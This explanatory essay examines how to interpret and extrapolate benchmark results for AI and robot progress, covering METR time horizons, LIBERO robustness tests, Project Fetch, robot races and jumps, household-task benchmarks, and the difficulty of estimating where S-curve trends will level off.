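METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, avoids the 100% ceiling by measuring how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which covers mostly software tasks. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's success from the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

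A simple version of the curve is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ fixes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If a robot succeeds at 80% of two-minute tasks and 20% of eight-minute tasks, the curve through both results has $h = 4$ minutes and $\beta = 2$. The next table shows what happens if its horizon then quadruples every year.

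| Year | 50% time horizon | Success on two-minute tasks | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 80% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 16 minutes | 98.5% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 64 minutes | 99.9% | 53% |
| 3 | 256 minutes | 99.99% | 95% |

A benchmark of two-minute tasks is nearly useless after a year, and a benchmark of one-hour tasks shows little until the second year. The horizon grows steadily throughout, and the formula has no upper limit because tasks can always be longer. In practice, somebody has to provide those longer tasks, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present collection.

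A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to dependable work. With $\beta = 2$, a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time only on tasks up to a tenth as long as its 50% horizon, which is about a minute and a half for the robot with a 16-minute horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

People disagree about what a growing horizon means, as well as about whether METR's trend will last. Each doubling adds as many minutes as all earlier progress put together. If capability were proportional to the horizon, one doubling between two versions of a model would be as large an advance as everything from the first computers to the older version, which seems implausible. An expert may need an hour for something that takes a beginner a week, but few people would call the expert 40 times as capable. If each doubling is instead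 an equal step in ability, an exponential trend in the horizon means linear progress in ability. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can take on tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much, even if it isn't twice as capable. But METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

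For robots, human time can be a much worse guide to difficulty. Humanoids finish half marathons, which take people hours, yet struggle to pick up a can, which takes people a second. METR counts only tasks that don't easily split into independent pieces, and a long run arguably fails that condition because each stride resembles the last. A time horizon for robots would need tasks more like assembling a wardrobe, where later steps depend on earlier ones.

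### How LIBERO filled up

Scores on LIBERO are close to the maximum partly because the test closely resembles the training. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that models are tested on the same tasks they trained on, with objects moved by amounts too small to see. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of soup and told the robot to pick up the dressing, it grasped the soup. When they instead replaced the instruction with random letters, it still fetched the dressing. With larger changes to the positions of objects or to the task, most scores fell from over 90% to about zero. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of attempts in one group of tasks with moved objects, where OpenVLA and the older π0 scored zero.

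Fei and colleagues made seven kinds of change to LIBERO, including four in this table, which gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Original LIBERO | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Different light | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 81.5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 61.0 |

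Three models that score within three points of each other on LIBERO are up to 55 points apart once the camera moves. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which somewhat understates them, since some put the camera twice as far away. Rewording the instruction lowered success rates less, apparently because the models make little use of it. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction, and its success rate fell nearly to zero when the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene.

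Later tests found the same weakness in newer models. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 22 disturbances, such as blurred images and delayed movements. The models' success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Two models had the same 95% score without disturbances, but their scores differed by almost eight points with them.

The choice of test can even reverse a ranking. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* compares π0.5 with a model that learned by trial and error and reasons before each movement. On LIBERO, π0.5 succeeds in 96.9% of attempts and the reasoning model in 74.4%. Given a new task in a familiar scene, π0.5 succeeds in 0.75% of attempts and the reasoning model in 57.4%. With the objects' positions swapped, the success rates are 20.8% for π0.5 and 57.5% for the reasoning model.

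Progress over the past year also looks different on a harder test. In October 2025, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% on LIBERO and 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. A year later, the model in *RoboSeed* scored 96.75% and 80.03%, with no extra training for LIBERO-Plus. The newer model was about ten points better on LIBERO-Plus but no better on LIBERO, so at least part of the LIBERO plateau is due to the benchmark rather than the robots.

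Scores on harder tests also approach 100%, but faster in some categories than in others. In *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), a model succeeds in 98.3% of LIBERO-Plus attempts with different lighting, but in only 66.0% with a different starting pose. As the easier categories near 100%, the average must rise more slowly, even if progress on starting poses continues at the same pace. Developers can also train for the changes a test introduces. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose.

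LIBERO-PRO itself stayed difficult for about a year. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on it, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*. The conditions were generous, because the model could prepare notes for each task beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* reports that the same model, without such preparation, scored 49.3% on the original LIBERO at medium reasoning effort and 80.6% at maximum effort. Putting these figures on one chart with the near-zero scores of 2025 would mix progress in the models with changes in how they were tested.

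### Choosing a score before extrapolating

A forecaster should choose the score before seeing the latest result, since afterwards it is too easy to pick the one with the most dramatic curve. The score should measure something the decision depends on, such as how often a person has to step in. The results should also be well away from both ends of the scale, say between 10% and 90%. If they aren't, a harder or longer test usually helps more than a cleverer formula. It is then worth repeating the forecast on a second reasonable scale. If one forecast shows acceleration and the other a plateau, the results don't show which is happening, and the forecaster should report both forecasts.

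No scale is uniquely correct. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the ranking of the robots, and for any series of rising scores, some such transformation produces a straight line. But people who use robots often have good reasons to prefer one scale to another.

As a robot improves, its value can level off for one buyer and jump for another. Suppose two warehouses buy the same robot, and its success rate rises from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%. In the first, an employee who is there anyway fixes each failure at a cost of $5, so the failures in a thousand attempts cost $500, then $50, then $5. The first improvement saves $450 and the second only $45. The second warehouse wants to run 500 attempts a night with nobody in the building, so it needs the robot to average less than one failure a night. The improvement to 99% is worth nothing to this warehouse,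 because the robot still fails about five times a night, but the improvement to 99.9% saves a whole night shift's wages.

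## What do recent before-and-after results in robotics show?

In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic asked eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the company divided them at random into two teams of four. One team could use Anthropic's language model, Claude, then at version Opus 4.1. The other had only the internet for help.

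Both teams had one day for eight tasks. They began by steering the dog with the manufacturer's controller. They then had to connect their own computers to it, read data from its video camera and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to write a program that would make the dog find and fetch the ball with nobody steering.

The team with Claude completed seven tasks and the other team completed six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot dog. There are several ways to connect, and some are described incorrectly online. The team without Claude believed one of the incorrect descriptions, discarded the easiest method, and still had no connection at lunchtime. The organisers eventually gave it a hint. Once the team without Claude had connected to the camera, it wrote its steering program faster than the other team did.

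*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second round with a newer model, Opus 4.7, and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, entered the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and each move to the next task. The model went through the tasks three times. The table gives the times for the four tasks that both human teams had completed.

| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks | Total lines of code |
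|---|---|---|
| Four people without Claude | 361 min | 1,136 |
| Four people with Opus 4.1 | 181 min | 10,309 |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 min 35 s | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the better human team. Across all five timed tasks that this team had completed, it was about 22 times as fast (12 minutes and 7 seconds against 264 minutes). Ilie and colleagues summarise this as "about 20 times faster".

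That figure doesn't measure how much Claude improved in a year, because the later result came from a different model working without people. The next table groups the results by model and by whether people took part.

| | With a team of four people | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 181 min | could not connect to the dog |
| Opus 4.7 | no test | 9 min 35 s |

The 20-fold gain compares opposite corners of this table, but comparing the two models requires two results from the same column. In the right-hand column the older model never finished, so no factor can be calculated, and the left-hand column has only one result. Four people with Opus 4.7 might well take longer than Opus 4.7 alone, since people need time to read, discuss and decide. The measured gain would then be less than 20-fold, even though the model would be the same.

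The goal was to have a robot dog fetch a ball, and neither round achieved that autonomously. In 2025, the Claude-assisted team's dog could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not bring it back. In 2026, Opus 4.7 got the dog behind the ball and tried to knock it towards the start, but had too little control to succeed. A rolling ball drifts off course, and whoever steers the dog has to notice the error, work out how the last command caused it, and adjust the next one. People managed this by hand after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the dog is capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think current models probably are too, given more time and supporting software.

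So one experiment shows a very large speedup on some tasks and no improvement in whether another task succeeds. If the time for the four tasks fell by the same factor again, it would drop by nine minutes to about 30 seconds, but the robot would still fail to bring back the ball.

The experiment was also small, with one team in each condition, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between 361 and 181 minutes was due to Claude and how much to one team's bad luck with a website. Opus 4.7 finished the timed tasks in all three trials, but a system with a true success rate of 37% would succeed three times in a row about one time in twenty.

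### Successive models on the same test

Running older and newer models through the same test removes the problem of the missing people. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several language models could control a range of robots, most of them simulated. The average normalised score rose from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released about a year later.

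The average combines very different results. In kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, where the models had to move a simulated arm directly, many never completed a task, and the best, Mythos Preview, succeeded in 5.5% of attempts. Newer models did reach, touch and grasp objects more often than the oldest ones. No model ever got the simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

The legged robots also had the advantage that the simulator paused while the model decided on its next command, which wouldn't happen in reality. Real-time control would take about 83 commands a second, and the models managed between 0.2 and 0.4, so they would need to be at least 200 times as fast. The scores don't show how quickly that gap is closing.

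In one of the tests, the model steered a simulated robot dog through eleven navigation tasks while a separate program moved its legs. The average score hardly changed from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, then rose clearly with Mythos Preview. Berman and colleagues call the plateau an artefact of averaging. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the score for getting round invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%, while the score for correcting an incomplete turn rose by 24 points and the score for returning to the start rose by 11. The plateau was still real for someone who needed all eleven skills equally, but it was short, and a forecaster who extended it would have missed the next gain.

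Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) makes a similar comparison over a much shorter period. The company had nine language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in rooms it hadn't seen, with partial credit for unfinished work. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* lists all nine scores, including those for three pairs of older and newer models.

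| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 20.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 28.4 |

These results are unusually well controlled, because the robot, tasks, practice and scoring were the same for every model. Scores also rose quickly, measured in points per month. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, and Artificial Analysis published the scores on 25 November.

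But the gains were uneven. All nine models already had perfect scores for walking to a goal without moving any packages. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher they put only five dishes in the rack. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the other seven tasks, such as playing a toy piano or adding numbers on an abacus. Even in those tasks, the robots avoided using their fingers where they could. Every time one put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms. Another 25 points would take the best score to about 96, and a model could hardly reach that without learning to load a washing machine.

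A large gain doesn't always require a better model, either. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra used real robot arms to try to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of four minutes, while the average cost of running it fell from $164 to $13 per attempt. If the two results had come a year apart, they would have looked like rapid progress in AI.

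A benchmark's average score also depends on which tasks it includes. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) is a manipulation benchmark with 42 simulated and 18 real tasks. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest simulation score, ahead of models made specifically for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that the model excelled at tasks that require general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. A couple more precision tasks might have put another model first. The article's author is often asked how quickly robots are improving, and he says that he doesn't know and doubts that anyone does.

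### Running and jumping

Results in sport avoid some of these difficulties because the units of measurement don't change from year to year. Fortune's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026) reports that the winning time in Beijing's half marathon for humanoids fell from 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds in 2025 to 50 minutes and 26 seconds in April 2026. The average speed rose from about 7.9 to 25.1 km/h, a factor of 3.2. The human record is about 57 minutes.

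The two winners came from different companies. X-Humanoid (2026) reports that it won in 2025, and Honor's robots took the top three places in the official 2026 ranking. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of the best robot in the field, but it doesn't show how much any one company's robot improved. Honor may have been working on long-distance running for years before its robot appeared in the results.

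Whether the robot was autonomous or remote-controlled matters less to this result than it did in the 100 metres, where adjusting for autonomy changed the starting figure considerably. The first robot across the line in 2026 was remote-controlled, also from Honor, and finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. It lost the title because the scoring rules favoured autonomous robots. Its speed was 3.3 times that of the 2025 winner, compared with 3.2 times for the autonomous robot that took the title. About 40% of the robots in the 2026 race navigated autonomously, so the winning time is weak evidence of how common that ability is.

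An Honor engineer attributed the performance partly to legs about 95 cm long and a powerful liquid-cooling system. Cooling is important in a long race because overheated motors shut down. Understanding AI gives an example from everyday work, Unitree's popular G1 humanoid. A year or two ago, it could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before having to cool down for half an hour, or sometimes an hour. Unitree improved the design, and operators now get five to 15 minutes of work for every ten minutes of rest. The robot can therefore work 33–60% of the time, up from roughly 8–14%. Better software alone would probably not have achieved this.

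High jump results roughly tripled in a year, an improvement similar to the half marathon's. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) reports that the best robot at the World Humanoid Robot Games cleared 0.95 metres in 2025 and 2.88 metres in 2026, both from a standing start. However, the bar's height is a poor measure of jumping ability because a tall robot already has much of its weight high above the ground.

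If the robot's centre of mass is 0.8 metres up when it stands and passes 0.2 metres above the bar, it rose 0.35 metres in 2025 and 2.28 metres in 2026. The energy a jump needs is proportional to this rise, so the 2026 robot needed about 6.5 times as much energy per kilogram. Take-off speed is proportional to the square root of the rise, so it increased from 2.6 to 6.7 metres per second, a factor of about 2.6. The improvement is therefore a factor of 3 in bar height, 6.5 in energy or 2.6 in take-off speed. The exact numbers would change with the robots' proportions.

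Scott Walter, research director at the robotics investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the records came mostly from optimising the robots' mechanics for a single task. The designers had removed hands, wrists and several other joints, which made the robots lighter and moved weight closer to the body. The sprinters couldn't stop without crashing and weren't fit to stand on the podium afterwards. Walter considers walking and running mostly solved, and manipulation the greatest remaining challenge.

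If he is right about the mechanics, part of the year's gain came from removing the robot's hands, which can't be repeated. Another year of equally rapid progress would have to come from other changes, such as stronger motors or better balance. The results also show very little about robots that need hands.

### Tasks that robots could not do yet

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 manipulation tasks that he thought would require advances in robotics. They included opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Understanding AI reports that about three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence had shown a robot doing ten of them.

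The robot's average success rate was 52%, and it took between four and ten times as long as a person on almost every task. Each task needed its own training. To teach the robot to turn a sock inside out, the researchers teleoperated it through 176 successful demonstrations, which took about eight hours.

Because the list had no earlier score, ten tasks out of 15 in under four months may be slower progress than it seems. Nobody knows how many of the tasks a robot could have learned in the summer of 2025 if someone had spent eight hours on each. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he had "wildly underestimated" what a robot can do with cameras and a simple gripper. He had expected turning a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but Physical Intelligence's robot had none. Some of the apparent progress therefore reflects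 one expert's overestimate of how difficult the tasks were.

In January 2026 Holson published a harder list, with tasks such as making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. Holson wrote the second list after seeing what robots could do with the first, so the change from ten successes in three and a half months to none in seven isn't clear evidence of a plateau. When an author keeps revising a list so that its tasks are slightly too hard for current robots, the results mainly measure how well he judges what robots can't yet do. Companies also tend to announce successes, so the lack of announcements could mean that several have tried and failed or that nobody has seriously tried.

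The second list is still useful because its tasks are now fixed. If a company solves eight of them in 2027 and reports how often the robot succeeds and how much training each task took, that will show real progress since January 2026.

Companies' own announcements usually leave out at least part of this. In August 2026, the robotics startup Generalist said its latest model could do a new task after a single human demonstration, and another startup, Skild AI, made a similar claim for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. One demonstration would be far fewer than the 176 for a sock, but the new tasks may be easier. Showing improvement from one model to the next would require giving the older and newer models the same tasks and counting the successes of both.

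### Household tasks in simulation

Public competitions hold more of these conditions fixed. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 full-length household tasks in a simulated home and, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Past Events*, supplied 10,000 demonstrations for training. The Robot Learning Collective won with a score of 26%, which measures the share of a task's goals that the robot achieved. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* shows that the winner completed the whole task in only 12.4% of attempts.

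The two measures sometimes disagree about how close the competitors were.

| Team in 2025 | Score with partial credit | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective | 26.0% | 12.4% |
| Comet (NVIDIA) | 25.1% | 11.4% |
| SimpleAI Robot | 15.9% | 10.8% |

The third team is ten points behind the winner with partial credit, but less than two points behind when only fully completed tasks count. Robot Learning Collective explains that the final test used ten versions of each task, or 500 attempts in all. The winner therefore completed 62 attempts and the third team 54. That difference of eight could easily be chance.

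The second challenge had 100 tasks. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) set 16 October as the deadline for entries and 4 November as the date for announcing the winners. Subtracting 26% from the winning score would not measure a year's progress, because half of the tasks and four of the seven scenes were new. If the 2026 winner scored 40% on the old tasks and 20% on the new ones, its overall score would be 30%. That would look like a gain of four points, although the gain on the old tasks would be 14 points.

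The new tasks could also be easier than the old ones. Each task still has 200 demonstrations, but their average length fell from over seven minutes in 2025 to just under six in 2026 (1,950 hours across 20,000 demonstrations). If the organisers reused the old demonstrations, the new ones average about four and a half minutes, which suggests shorter tasks. A comparison of the two winners should therefore use only the 50 tasks that appeared in both years, and even then the 2026 winner would have had more training data. BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) now bars teams from repeating attempts and submitting only the best ones, which helps future comparisons.

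NVIDIA's RoboLab benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison for manipulation, because older and newer models attempt the same 120 simulated tasks. The table shows success rates from NVIDIA's leaderboard. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 are successive models from Physical Intelligence.

| Model | All tasks | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 20.2% | 2.9% |
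| π0.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 13.5% |
| Lakeside | 51.0% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| AMP1 | 86.0% | 86.8% | 79.1% |

With at least 1,200 attempts per model, chance explains very little of these differences. The improvement is large on any scale, but which step was larger depends on the scale. The success rate rose 5.6-fold from π0 to π0.5 and 3.1-fold from π0.5 to AMP1, so the first step is larger as a ratio. The second is larger in percentage points (58 against 23) and in log-odds (2.8 against 2.0).

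NVIDIA classes the leading model, AMP1, as a language-model agent, while the π models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. AMP1 also receives depth measurements, which the π models and Lakeside do not. Among models with the same sensor inputs as π0.5, Lakeside scores highest, so the best result on those inputs rose from 28% to 51%, compared with AMP1's 86%. Depth measurements alone don't guarantee a high score, since two other systems that use them score only 34% and 42%. Extending the trend in the π models' scores would not have predicted the jump to 86%.

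NVIDIA says that the models rank in much the same order as in RoboArena, a benchmark in which volunteers compare pairs of policies on real robots. That supports the claim that the newer models are better. It doesn't show that a model with three times the success rate in simulation would succeed three times as often in a real kitchen, because a ranking gives only the order of the models, not the size of the gaps between them. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered as RoboArena evaluators often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. A team could improve its rank without improving its model by dropping comparisons that its model is losing.

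### What worked in early 2026

None of these benchmarks covers all the work people might want robots to do. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, rated 14 practical tasks by how close robots were to doing them autonomously in February 2026.

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
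| Works in the laboratory | sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Commercial use | picking and placing varied items in a warehouse; navigating underwater |

All three navigation tasks were already in at least limited use, but only one of the 11 other tasks was. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to tolerance for error. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouses are a partial exception because their owners can arrange them to suit the robot.

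They think the main obstacle is the lack of generalisation. Most demonstrations show a robot with extra training for one task in one setting, and success falls as the objects become more varied. In one 24-hour run, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins with a success rate of 99.4%. Physical Intelligence reported 95% for T-shirts and shorts, but 75% for harder items such as jeans. Comparing a napkin result from one year with a jeans result from the next could wrongly suggest that laundry robots had got worse.

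Nine months later, Artificial Analysis found much the same division between navigation and manipulation. It used a simulator to test general language models that had no special training in handling clothes, so their zero for laundry doesn't mean that the specialised robots had made no progress. Both results are compatible with some machines folding towels for paying customers while others can't put a sock in a drum.

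Repeating the survey with the same task definitions could provide a useful before-and-after comparison. It would show which tasks had moved up a category, but not how much progress each move represented, since the step from laboratory to pilot may be far longer than the step from pilot to commercial use. It could also miss progress within a category. In May, Understanding AI saw a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that took about 40 seconds to put each box into a chute, and its maker, Galbot, said newer installations were twice as fast. Doubling the speed would matter a great deal in a warehouse but wouldn't change the task's rating.

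### The results side by side

The table lists the main comparisons by domain. It gives the date of each test or competition where known, and the publication date otherwise.

| Domain and test | Earlier result | Later result | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot programming: four set-up tasks in Project Fetch | August 2025: 181 min | June 2026: 9 min 35 s | Tasks | Newer model; no human team |
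| Robot programming: autonomous ball retrieval in Project Fetch | August 2025: failed | June 2026: failed | Goal | Newer model; no human team |
| Language models controlling a simulated humanoid | GPT-6 Astra: 46.1 out of 100 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 71.0 out of 100 (both published November 2026) | Tasks, robot, practice, scoring | Model |
| Running: Beijing half marathon | 2025: 2 h 40 min 42 s | April 2026: 50 min 26 s | Type of race | Winning company and robot |
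| Jumping: standing high jump | August 2025: 0.95 m | August 2026: 2.88 m | Event | Robot, with a body specialised for one task |
| Manipulation: Holson's lists | September to December 2025: 10 of 15 tasks | January to early September 2026: no announced solutions | Author of the lists | New and harder tasks |
| Manipulation: BEHAVIOR | November 2025: 26% with partial credit | Winners due 4 November 2026 | 50 tasks; 200 demonstrations per task | 50 more tasks; four new scenes |
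| Manipulation: RoboLab | π0: 5.0%; π0.5: 28.0% | AMP1: 86.0% | 120 tasks | Type of model; sensor inputs; number of attempts |

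## Can early data show where a trend will level off?

Some measures have no built-in ceiling, such as the number of parcels a robot sorts between failures. A forecaster who expects such a measure to follow an S-curve needs an estimate of the ceiling. Two results aren't enough to provide one, as the sprint times showed. Longer series often aren't enough either until growth has begun to slow, and by then a forecast of the slowdown is less useful.

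### Different ceilings, same early results

The table shows the average number of parcels that three hypothetical robots sort between failures. Each robot improves along a different curve.

| Year | Logistic, ceiling of 400 | Logistic, ceiling of 2,000 | Exponential, no ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20 |
| 2 | 40.9 | 40.2 | 40 |
| 3 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 80 |
| 4 | 136 | 155 | 160 |
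| 6 | 280 | 511 | 640 |
| 10 | 392 | 1,703 | 10,240 |

In the first four tests, the columns differ from one another by at most about 2.5%. Just to reduce the standard error of the year 3 result to 2.5%, a laboratory would have to record about 1,600 failures, which means sorting about 128,000 parcels. Yet by year 10 the third robot sorts 26 times as many parcels between failures as the first.

The first robot is already at a fifth of its ceiling in year 3. If it had the same early growth rate as the exponential, it would be about a fifth below the exponential by then. But the curve's parameters are all fitted together, and slightly faster early growth hides the bend almost completely.

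Sandberg and colleagues point out that three perfect measurements are enough, in principle, to determine a logistic curve. For results $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ at equal intervals, the ceiling $L$ follows from

$$\frac{1}{L} = \frac{\frac{1}{y_1y_3} - \frac{1}{y_2^2}}{\frac{1}{y_1} + \frac{1}{y_3} - \frac{2}{y_2}}.$$

If a robot sorts 10, 20 and then 38 parcels between failures, a logistic curve through those results levels off at 200. If the third result is 39, the curve levels off at 400. At 40 the ceiling is infinite, and at 41 no logistic curve fits. Changing one measurement by less than 3% can therefore double the long-term forecast.

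Real growth also needn't slow down the way a logistic curve does. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows at a constant exponential rate until it reaches half its ceiling, and then slows. Below that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements contain no information about the ceiling. Similarly, a robot could improve steadily while handling rigid boxes, then improve more slowly once it has to handle the soft bags that make up the rest of the warehouse's stock, and its results with boxes wouldn't show that the slowdown was coming.

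### How much of the curve is enough?

Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five measurements taken before the inflection point, where the curve rises fastest. The true ceiling was 1, and the last measurement was at about 27% of it. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the measurements. Over 500 repetitions, their estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when they also supplied the true growth rate.

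These averages look better than they should. Before each fit, the researchers treated every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, so an estimate based on no data would have been 1, which is also the true ceiling. They also warn that an estimate from a single series is far less certain than the average of 500. A forecaster has only one series and can rarely rule out in advance ceilings more than twice the true one.

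Estimates of the ceiling improve as the data cover more of the curve. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. Their rule of thumb is that the error in the ceiling will be under 20%, with 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, recalls 40,000 fits and a confidence level of 95%, so the exact figures are a little uncertain. The rule doesn't help early in a trend, because it requires data up to at least the inflection point. It also assumes that the growth is logistic.

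Modis adds that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings and that noisy data make the bias worse. He therefore fits each series several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling that still seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

Epidemics are a useful comparison because they also grow exponentially at first, and new figures are available daily. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) models a lockdown in which people leave circulation at one rate and return at another. Infections gradually pass from fast exponential growth to a second exponential phase. If the lockdown is strict enough, the second phase is a decline and the epidemic peaks; otherwise, it is slower growth. The curve bends in both cases, so the bend doesn't show whether infections will fall or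 keep rising more slowly.

With Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, the model gave a 26% probability that the lockdown would bring infections to a peak. The 95% range of forecasts included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. Infections peaked around 18 April. This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because events with a 26% probability happen about one time in four, and Spain tightened its lockdown the day after the data ended.

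Better data wouldn't have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues also simulated an epidemic with no measurement errors. With the parameters they chose, infections double every 1.7 days at first and eventually every 31 days, so growth slows but doesn't stop. Given these perfect data, the model still left a wide range of possible futures, including a 3% chance that the lockdown would end the growth. A robot trend that starts to flatten might likewise be settling into slower, steady growth, well below any ceiling.

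### The dispute over METR's time horizons

Researchers recently disagreed about whether a trend in software, rather than robotics, had begun to level off. METR had found that the length of task leading AI models complete half the time, called their time horizon, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani replied in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve fits the data at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-curve to data from 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and placed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. By their account, the number of hours added to the time horizon each year had already begun to fall.

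A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The leading models released just before and after the estimated inflection date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling would be a little over three hours.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measured errors. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of 20% counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared errors in the horizons themselves. An error of 20% is about one minute for the first GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and about 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 173 minutes. Once squared, the second error counts about 1,000 times as much as the first, so the latest few models largely determine their S-curve.

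The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR hadn't chosen its line to minimise errors in minutes, and the S-curve has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair. A better comparison would have used an exponential fitted to the same minutes in the same way.

The evidence for a slowdown was also thin. Only three of the 15 models came out after the supposed inflection point, and METR's 95% interval for the last of those three ran from 81 to 411 minutes. METR says it didn't use a logistic curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small differences can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings, when the data cover only the left side of the curve.

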